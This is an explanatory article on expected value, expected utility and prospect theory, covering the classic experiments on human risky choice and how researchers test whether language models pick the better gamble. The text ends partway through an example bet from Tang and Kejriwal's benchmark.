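# Testing language models with the classic experiments on risky choice

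## Expected value, expected utility and what counts as a violation

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice among options with uncertain outcomes. Since the 1950s economists and psychologists have tested it by asking people to choose between gambles, which pay different amounts with given probabilities, and have found that people depart from the theory in regular ways. Since 2022 researchers have put the same choices to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know whether the models pick the better gamble or repeat human errors, and whether a given model has a stable attitude to risk. This matters because people now let such systems act for them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent serves its user badly when it takes more or less risk than the user's goals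 call for.

Economists use expected utility theory both to describe how people choose and to prescribe how they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that if people don't choose as the theory describes, that does not settle whether they should. A choice that departs from the theory may therefore be a mistake by the chooser, or it may only mean that the economist's prediction was wrong.

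### Expected value and the St. Petersburg game

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 50% chance of paying $20 and a 50% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10. Someone who played it many times would win about $10 a round on average. Early probability theorists took this figure to be what the gamble was worth to anyone.

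In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described a game that made trouble for the rule. His version used a die. In 1728 another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, replaced the die with a coin. A player tosses the coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected value is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

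and this sum has no limit. A chooser who goes by expected value should pay any price to play. Yet nobody of good sense would give even 20 coins, as Cramer wrote in a letter that appears in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). A player who pays 20 comes out ahead only if the first five tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32.

Cramer argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If the worth of a sum grows with its square root, the game has a finite worth, equal to that of a sure payment of about 2.9 coins. Nicolas Bernoulli was not satisfied. He thought that people turn the game down because they treat a very small chance of a large prize as no chance at all, and when he set the smallest probabilities to zero, he got a value of about 2 coins. Prospect theory, the best-known modern account of how people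 actually choose, adjusts both the payoffs, as Cramer did, and the probabilities, as Bernoulli did.

The payoff side won the eighteenth-century argument, largely through Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), he imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, although its expected value is 10,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each. Bernoulli called this worth utility. He proposed that each extra ducat adds utility in inverse proportion to what its owner already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Under that rule the coin game is worth 2 ducats to someone who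 owns nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, about 4 to someone with 100 and about 6 to someone with 1,000. The game is named after St. Petersburg, whose academy published the paper.

Expected utility is the same sum as expected value, with each payoff replaced by its worth to the chooser. This replacement does not permanently solve the puzzle, because paying the prizes in units of utility instead of money makes the sum infinite again, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains. Some theorists, including the economist Kenneth Arrow, concluded that utility must have an upper limit.

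### Attitudes to risk

If a chooser's utility for a sum is its square root, the earlier gamble, a 50% chance of $20, has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24. The chooser would find a sure $5 exactly as good, because √5 is also about 2.24. This sure amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. The $5 gap between it and the expected value of $10 is the risk premium. Dividing the gap by the expected value gives (5 − 10) / 10 = −0.5, which can be compared across gambles of different sizes.

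A chooser who values a gamble below its expected value, as this one does, is risk-averse. If utility rises in proportion to money, the certainty equivalent is $10, the premium is zero and the chooser is risk-neutral. If utility is the square of the amount of money, the certainty equivalent is about $14.14, the premium is +0.41 and the chooser is risk-seeking. Within the theory, the shape of the utility curve determines the chooser's attitude to risk. Lecture notes from Ohio State University state that risk aversion is equivalent to a curve that flattens as money grows. Papers differ on the sign of the premium. Mikaelson and colleagues subtract the certainty equivalent from the expected value, so a positive premium in their work indicates risk aversion.

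A gamble's value also depends on the wealth of the person taking it. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic rule, the same gamble is worth $7.32 to someone who owns $10, $9.54 to someone who owns $100 and $9.95 to someone who owns $1,000. Bernoulli noted that expected value is a good enough guide when the stakes are tiny relative to a person's wealth. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin used this observation to argue against expected utility theory as a description of how people choose. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, and a single utility function over total wealth governs her choices. She must then also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. The declining value of extra money is therefore hard to accept as the only explanation for marked caution over small stakes, and most experiments use small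 stakes.

### The axioms

Why should anyone multiply utilities by probabilities, rather than combine them in some other way? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s by starting from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their four axioms, which in plain words are these:

- Completeness. The chooser can compare any two options, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
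- Transitivity. If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

In symbols, with ≽ for "is at least as good as", independence is the condition that

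if A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

for every gamble C and every probability p above zero. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

Suppose someone prefers a sure $9 to a 50% chance of $20. Now suppose she has only a 20% chance of receiving whichever option she chooses, and otherwise gets nothing. The options become a 20% chance of $9 and a 10% chance of $20, and independence requires her to still choose the $9 option. If she switches, no utility function can fit both choices. With the utility of nothing set at zero, her first choice means that u(9) is greater than 0.5 × u(20). Multiplying both sides by 0.2 shows that 0.2 × u(9) is greater than 0.1 × u(20), so the $9 option still has the higher expected utility. Many people do switch in pairs of this kind. The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous pair.

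Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the chooser acts to maximize the expected value of some utility function. Their proof also gives a way to measure utility. If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. We then offer her a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she finds the gamble exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

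A ranking of outcomes is not enough for this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. She prefers being dry without an umbrella to being dry with one, and likes being wet least. If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. The better choice therefore depends on the distances between the utilities, which researchers can infer from choices between gambles.

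Critics object to the continuity axiom because it implies that some small enough risk of death is worth accepting for $10, though people take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a banknote. Independence is more contested, since many people who violate it in Allais's problems see nothing foolish in their choices on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rival theories, lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility covers all rational preferences. Calling a chooser irrational for violating expected utility theory therefore requires a further argument.

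### Three standards of rationality

Studies of language models often use the word "rational" without specifying a standard. The strictest standard is to maximize expected value, which permits only risk neutrality. A looser one is to maximize expected utility, with a utility curve of any shape. The loosest requires only that the chooser's preferences fit into a single ranking, without cycles. Four patterns of choice show how much these standards differ.

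| Pattern of choice | Maximizes expected value? | Could maximize some expected utility? | Consistent ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a 50% chance of $20 to a sure $9, and a 10% chance of $20 to a 20% chance of $9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers a sure $9 to a 50% chance of $20, and a 20% chance of $9 to a 10% chance of $20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers a sure $9 to a 50% chance of $20, but a 10% chance of $20 to a 20% chance of $9 | No | No | Yes |
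| Prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C | No | No | No |

The chooser in the second row is risk-averse but breaks no axiom, since square-root utility produces exactly these choices. A study that scores answers by expected value will mark two of her answers wrong. A simple rule generates the choices in the third row. The chooser takes the gamble with the better worst payoff or, if the worst payoffs are equal, the one with the bigger prize. Someone who follows this rule gives the same answers every time and her preferences never form a cycle, but no utility function fits her choices.

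Circular preferences are more serious because they can cost the chooser money for nothing. Someone who holds A and has the preferences in the last row will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A. She then has A again but is a dollar poorer, and she could repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

Choosing a dominated option violates expected utility for anyone who prefers more money to less. An option is dominated if another matches or beats it however things turn out. For example, a sure $10 dominates a sure $9. Taking a 40% chance of $20 over a 50% chance of the same prize is a similar mistake, and no attitude to risk can justify it. Because these questions test competence rather than taste, they show errors more clearly than a choice between a safe option and a risky one. When choosers divide a budget instead of picking one of two options, economists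 use a condition called GARP to check whether their choices are consistent.

"Consistent" also has a looser sense in this literature. Mikaelson and colleagues call a model stable if small changes in wording or order don't change its choices, and consistent if its attitude to risk stays the same across different kinds of situations. A chooser can satisfy every axiom and still be cautious with money but bold with something else, so inconsistency in their sense is not in itself a violation.

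### What a "choice" is for a language model

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To run an experiment, researchers describe two gambles in the prompt and ask for the answer A or B. Software then draws a token according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40% at temperature 1, it will answer A about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and every time at temperature 0. The same slight preference can therefore look inconsistent in a study run at temperature 1 and firm in a study run at temperature 0. Answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing first, can also vary because the working can differ from run to run.

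An experiment on people usually has many participants. Researchers who test a model instead send it the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh context so that it has no record of its earlier answers. Fifty such answers are not equivalent to answers from fifty participants, because people's answers vary with their tastes as well as their hesitation, while the repeated answers show only how consistently one model responds to one wording.

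Mikaelson and colleagues estimated a model's certainty equivalent from repeated choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Their basic gamble was a 50% chance of 20 "Tokens", an imaginary currency unrelated to the tokens of text. They paired it with eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15, and gave the model each choice 50 times at temperature 1. They balanced the order of the options because a model that tends to pick the first one could otherwise seem cautious or bold. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of answers that took each sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%. The steps between the sure amounts limit the precision. If a model prefers the gamble to 9 Tokens but takes any sure amount of 10 or more, its curve crosses 50% at about 9.5, and they treat a value of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality.

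In other designs, the model gives a number directly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, described the St. Petersburg game to 28 models, with prizes starting at $2, and asked for the most each would pay to play, as a single dollar figure. They collected 10 answers per model at temperature 0 and 30 at temperature 0.7, and used each model's median as its data point, so the study has 28 observations of the original game at each temperature. Most of these medians were finite, but some models answered "infinity", and a single such answer would make an average useless.

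No model in these experiments receives the money. People, too, often answer questions about imaginary payoffs, and Mikaelson and colleagues cite research in which most subjects became considerably more cautious once the money was real. Answers about imaginary payoffs are even harder to interpret when they come from a language model, which has little use for dollars and has no wealth for Bernoulli's rule to apply to unless the prompt specifies it. Its training text is also full of reports on how humans choose between gambles, so a cautious answer may reflect the model's own attitude to risk, if it has one, or a guess at what a human user would want. Even a chooser who sincerely prefers the sure amount may either dislike risk or simply have no use for the larger sum. Neutral answers are easier to interpret. If a model maximizes the expected number of units of some good, and nothing suggests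 that extra units become more valuable as they accumulate, Mikaelson and colleagues regard that as especially strong evidence of risk neutrality.

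## What the experiments on people found

### Allais's problems

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented an audience of economists in Paris with choices meant to show that the independence axiom is wrong. He published them the next year. The best-known pair, in dollars, starts with a choice between A and B:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

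The second choice is between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people choose A over B, and D over C. Each answer seems sensible, since a sure million is a lot to put at risk, while chances of 10% and 11% feel much the same. Yet no utility function produces both answers. With amounts in millions and the utility of nothing set at zero, choosing A means that

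u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), and therefore 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5).

Choosing D means that 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1), which is the exact opposite.

Let G be a gamble with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Option A is an 11% chance of $1 million plus an 89% chance of $1 million, and B is an 11% chance of G plus the same 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing the shared 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Within each pair, the options differ only in whether the 11% chance is of $1 million or of G, so independence requires the same preference in both. Allais thought people's usual answers were reasonable and the axiom was at fault.

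Few people have experience with millions, so the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky tried a version with ordinary sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of their 72 respondents, 82% preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% preferred the chance of 2,500. In all, 61% of respondents made the majority choice both times.

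### Kahneman and Tversky's problems

The respondents were students and university staff in Israel. The sums were hypothetical amounts of Israeli pounds. The median family's net income at the time was about 3,000 pounds a month. Each row of the table is a choice between a smaller, more likely amount and a larger, less likely one. Kahneman and Tversky posed each choice twice, once with the amounts as gains and once as losses.

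| Smaller amount | Larger amount | Chose the smaller amount (gains) | Chose the smaller amount (losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 8% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 58% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 86% | 8% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 27% | 70% |

The second row repeats the first row's problem with both probabilities divided by four. Independence therefore requires the same choice in both, as with the $9 and $20 options earlier. But the share taking the 3,000 fell from 80% to 35%, and more than half of the 95 respondents violated expected utility. Economists call this the common-ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky explained it by the special appeal of certainty: cutting a chance from 100% to 25% makes an option less attractive than cutting it from 80% to 20% does. Certainty can't be the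 whole explanation, because the last two rows show a similar switch and contain no sure option. The effect also occurs with prizes other than money. When the prizes were holidays, 78% preferred a sure week in England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances were cut to 10% for the week and 5% for the tour, 67% preferred the tour.

The last column shows what Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect: when gains become losses, the majority preference reverses in every row. In the first row, 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. This result rules out the simple explanation that people are cautious over gains because they dislike variable outcomes, since the sure loss has no variability and a better expected value.

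### The same outcomes described differently

In another pair of problems, only the starting point changed. Kahneman and Tversky told one group of 70 people that they had just received 1,000, and offered them either another 500 for certain or a 50% chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the sure amount. They told a second group, of 68, that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% took the gamble. In both groups, the safe option leaves 1,500 and the gamble leaves an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. If people cared only about how much money they ended up with, as in Bernoulli's theory, the two groups would have answered alike.

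The most famous example of a framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same story with the results described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

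Another problem in the same article drew answers that are much harder to defend than the usual answers to Allais's problems. In it, 150 people made two decisions side by side. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both of these choices were accepting a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better however things turn out. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

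### Unknown odds and reversed preferences

The problems so far state every probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with equal numbers of red and green balls and one with red and green balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, as if red and green each had less than a 50% chance in the second urn. This is inconsistent, because the two chances must add up to 100%. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. It may be weaker than the thought experiment suggests. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided budgets among three assets, only one of which had a known chance of paying out. On average the subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity, with large differences between individuals, and their choices fitted expected utility about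 as well as choices with known odds did.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people's preferences can depend on how a researcher asks about them. A 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. Given pairs like this, many people choose the gamble with the more likely prize but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Suppose someone prices the $90 gamble at $12 and the $10 gamble at $8, yet prefers the $10 gamble in a direct choice. If the prices are sincere, she prefers the $90 gamble to a sure $10, the sure $10 to the $10 gamble, and the $10 gamble to the $90 gamble. Her preferences form a cycle, so a trader could use the money pump on her. Studies that compare choosers' attitudes to risk therefore can't treat choices and stated prices as interchangeable measures.

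### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a theory to explain these answers. Like expected utility theory, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a weight and adds the results. But in their theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. People also replace each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones.

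Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on both parts. They recruited 25 graduate students and had each of them choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, a close relative of the price list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury later made standard. The value function they fitted is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

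The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten slightly as amounts grow, in both directions. The factor of 2.25 is the estimate of loss aversion: a loss counts for more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, each weight would equal its probability. At 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79. All of these numbers are medians, and the students differed a good deal from one another. They also describe choices with stated odds. People who have to learn the odds from experience often seem to give rare events too little weight.

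A gamble with a single payoff is worth w(p) × v(x), which is enough to work through the choice between 3,000 and 4,000. A gain of 4,000 has 1.288 times the value of a gain of 3,000, because (4,000 / 3,000)^0.88 = 1.288. In the first problem the weight of an 80% chance is 0.607, so the gamble's value relative to the sure 3,000 is

0.607 × 1.288 ≈ 0.78.

The chooser takes the sure amount. In the second problem the weights of the 20% and 25% chances are 0.261 and 0.291, and the riskier option's relative value is

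(0.261 / 0.291) × 1.288 ≈ 1.16.

Now she takes the chance of 4,000. The weights alone cause the switch, because with true probabilities the relative value would be 0.80 × 1.288 ≈ 1.03 in both problems, and she would choose the 4,000 each time. For losses, with γ at 0.69, the same calculation gives an 80% chance of losing 4,000 as 0.86 times as bad as a sure loss of 3,000, and a 20% chance of losing 4,000 as 1.13 times as bad as a 25% chance of losing 3,000. Both figures match the majority's choices.

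For gambles with several payoffs, the 1979 theory applied the weighting function to each probability separately, which could make a dominated gamble look better than the one that dominates it. In the 1992 version, the weight of a gain is w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more). In the Allais problem with ordinary sums, the gamble has a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 99% chance of at least 2,400. The 2,500 therefore gets a weight of w(0.33) ≈ 0.33, and the 2,400 gets w(0.99) − w(0.33) ≈ 0.58. The two weights add up to only 0.91, so the 1% chance of nothing lowers the total weight by almost 9%, and the gamble is worth 0.92 times the sure 2,400. In the second problem, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 1.02 times the 34% chance of 2,400, so the theory reproduces both majority answers. The second margin is small, however, and the formula is less reliable for probabilities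 as close to certainty as 99%.

Because people overweight small chances, the theory also implies that they will seek risk in some gambles and avoid it in others. The students' median certainty equivalent for a 5% chance of winning $100 was $14, above the expected value of $5, which is risk-seeking. For a 95% chance it was $78, below the expected $95, which is risk-averse. Losses reversed the pattern. The median response treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $8, which is risk-averse, and a 95% chance as equal to a sure loss of $84, which is risk-seeking. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it. Describing someone as "risk-averse" is therefore incomplete without the odds and whether the payoffs are gains or losses.

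Loss aversion applies to gambles that mix gains and losses. The students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they stood to win about $202. Loss aversion helps explain Rabin's puzzle about caution over small stakes. Someone whose choices fit the 1992 estimates would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, because a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain, but would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $3,000.

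Other theories also treat the answers as real preferences, including one based on regret. Someone who turns down a sure 3,000 and wins nothing knows exactly what she gave up. If she instead chooses between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, either choice can win nothing when the other would have paid, and missing 4,000 hurts more than missing 3,000. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that a regret formula the economist David Bell proposed in 1982 can produce both majority answers.

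Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 156 money managers counts against regret as the full explanation. The payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones share index rose by the next day. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. In a second problem, both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and the other payoffs stayed the same. The change affects only cases where both options pay the same amount, so there is nothing to regret in them. Still, 53% of the managers took the sure $25,000 in the first problem and the chance of $75,000 in the second.

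### Replications and random error

Most of these results replicate. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the original result for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker. The pattern also persists with real money. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article includes a common-ratio pair for which one participant in ten actually played for cash. In the first problem, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but in the second only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45.

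A pattern of choices can replicate without reflecting a preference, because people do not answer consistently. When the students in the 1992 study valued the same gambles again in a later session, their answers in the two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55. A student's caution about likely gains was also almost unrelated to her caution about unlikely losses. People therefore barely meet the standard of having a stable attitude to risk, which is relevant when testing whether a language model meets it.

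Random error can produce a common-ratio effect in someone whose underlying preferences obey expected utility. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If her random errors stay the same size, they change more of her choices, and her answers move closer to 50:50. If the errors follow a bell curve and she takes the sure 3,000 in 80% of attempts, she would choose the 25% chance of 3,000 in about 58% of attempts at the problem with 25% and 20% chances, although her preference has not changed. The same applies to a language model that answers at a temperature above zero.

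Random drift of this kind moves the share closer to 50% but not past it. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore counts a common-ratio effect only if a majority takes the safer option in the first problem and a majority takes the riskier one in the second. Kahneman and Tversky's result meets this test, since 80% took the safer option in the first problem and 35% did in the second. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the test to 143 experiments from a 2023 survey by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues. Almost four in five showed at least some shift in the expected direction, but the majority switched from the safer option to the riskier one in only 41%, and from the riskier to the safer in 7%.

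In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. For example, a participant states the sure amount she considers as good as an 80% chance of a prize. She then states the amount for which a 25% chance would be as good as a 20% chance of the same prize. Under expected utility theory, the two amounts should be equal. The researchers found no systematic common-ratio effect among 900 participants, which seemed to overturn decades of results.

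Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations are biased too. If utility is a curved function of money, errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a gamble's utility no longer balance out once the participant converts that utility into money, and the resulting bias can differ between the two questions. They prove that almost any pair of average valuations is therefore compatible with expected utility, so comparing the averages can neither confirm nor refute the theory. Their own test assumes that errors don't systematically favour one side. A defender of expected utility who allows errors of any kind can explain even 80% and 35%. Suppose 60% of people really prefer the safer option and always take it in the first problem, while the other 40% take it by mistake half the time, so that 80% of choices are for the safer option. If in the second problem the first group errs half the time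 and the second group never does, that share falls to 30%. Allowing such errors makes expected utility compatible with almost any result. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory, a test that allows them rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 runs, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

The two sides agree that the effect depends on the numbers in the problem. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated how a chooser who follows prospect theory would respond to 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. The chooser switched in only 383, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problem, which offers a sure 3,000 or a gamble with an expected value of 3,200. If a researcher picks the amounts at random, even someone with a strong common-ratio effect will therefore usually look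 like an expected-utility maximizer.

### Preference or miscalculation

A newer objection is that the answers, though systematic, have little to do with risk. If so, a language model that gives the usual human answers may be repeating a mistake in valuation rather than showing an attitude to risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, the economist Ryan Oprea (2024) showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each held $25 and 10 that were empty. In the gamble, the participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In what Oprea called the mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, here $22.50, for certain. The mirror has no risk, so any price a participant puts on it other than its exact value is a mistake.

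The 184 participants in the main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with gambles. They overpriced mirrors with few full boxes and underpriced mirrors with many, and these errors reversed when the boxes held losses. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who made larger errors in mirrors also tended to depart further from expected value in gambles (correlation 0.62). If the pattern came from a taste for risk, people should show it in gambles but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. Oprea concluded that the classic results are largely mistakes, which people make because a gamble's value is hard to work out.

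Critics think the experiment mainly measured confusion. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn reports a reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant priced mirrors at their exact value and gambles as prospect theory predicts. Of all participants, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. In this design, careless answers can resemble the ones prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a price near the middle of the scale will overprice a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50, and underprice a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50.

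Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors in the comprehension questions, the average price of a mirror still departs from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and errors in pricing mirrors still correlate with departures in pricing gambles. He adds that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they worked through them. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, a further critique, attributes the mirror errors to the pricing method. In its test, 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes, and those who avoided this mistake priced mirrors much closer to their true value.

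Oprea's averages are good evidence that some people make prospect-theory errors where there is no risk. They are weaker evidence about Kahneman and Tversky's own problems, which asked people to choose between two options rather than name a price. Careless choices pull the shares towards 50%, so they cannot explain why 80% chose one way in one problem and 65% chose the opposite way in another. Studies that used mirrors in this simpler format disagree so far. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between gambles, while Simonsohn cites one by Wu in which people treated the two very differently.

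## Testing whether a model picks the better bet

When someone turns down the gamble with the higher expected value, it is hard to tell whether she dislikes risk or has misjudged the gamble's value. A researcher can avoid this problem by telling the chooser to maximize expected gains, so that the question has a correct answer. Tang and Kejriwal (2022) used this idea to build a benchmark in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, which they believed was the first of its kind for language models. Kejriwal explained in *Putting the Rational Thinking Skills of Language Models to the Test* (Anderson, 2023), an article from their university, that they chose bets because one can describe most decisions mathematically as a bet.

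### The models and the prizes

Tang and Kejriwal tested BERT, an early language model that Google used in its search engine, and three later models of the same family: RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird. They left larger models such as GPT-3 for later work. Because BERT and its relatives do not write replies as a chatbot does, the researchers posed multiple-choice questions by attaching each possible answer to the question in turn. The model scored each combination, and the researchers converted the score to a number between 0 and 1. The models needed training for this task, so Tang and Kejriwal first fine-tuned them on 73,546 questions from SWAG, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning about everyday situations. The models then answered between 77% and 85% of SWAG's validation questions correctly.

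The prizes in the bets were everyday objects. Five were valuable (a car, a house, a diamond, an aeroplane and a computer) and five were cheap (a pen, paper, water, a slipper and a sock). Before asking about bets, the researchers checked whether the models ranked the valuable objects above the cheap ones. They paired every valuable object with every cheap one, which gave 25 questions, and asked each question in four wordings. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%.

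With only the commonsense training, the models beat guessing in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and wording. BERT scored 68% when the answers used the word "expensive" but 36% when "valuable" replaced it. Tang and Kejriwal then fine-tuned the models on similar questions about other objects, and accuracy rose to between 92% and 100% for every wording. They concluded that the models probably already had the information about value and needed to learn the question format.

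The journal version, *Can language representation models think in bets?* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2023), includes as a control a simple classifier that averages the words in a text and ignores their order. It scored 100% in two of the wordings, in which the right answer repeats the name of the valuable object, so those questions can be answered without using word order. It scored 32% and 28% in the other two, where every answer contains the same objects and only the order matters. The four fine-tuned models did well in all the wordings, so they must have used more than this shortcut.

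### One bet, scored two ways

A typical question describes a coin toss in which the speaker wins a diamond on heads and loses a pen on tails. The model must choose whether she should bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all to maximize her expected gains. Other versions replace the coin with a die that lands even or odd, or with a card that is red or black. The chances are always 50:50, and each version has 100 test questions.

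Whoever bets also stakes some money, which she gets back if she picks the right side and loses otherwise. The question doesn't mention this wager, because Tang and Kejriwal did not want a model to fail merely through weakness with numbers. They assumed that it is at least the value of the cheap object and at most half the difference between the two objects' values. Suppose the diamond is worth H = $1,000, the pen L = $2 and the wager X = $100. The formulas in the article's appendix then give these expected gains:

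- Bet on heads: 0.5 × (H − X) = $450.
- Bet on tails: 0.5 × (−L − X) = −$51.
- Don't bet: $0.

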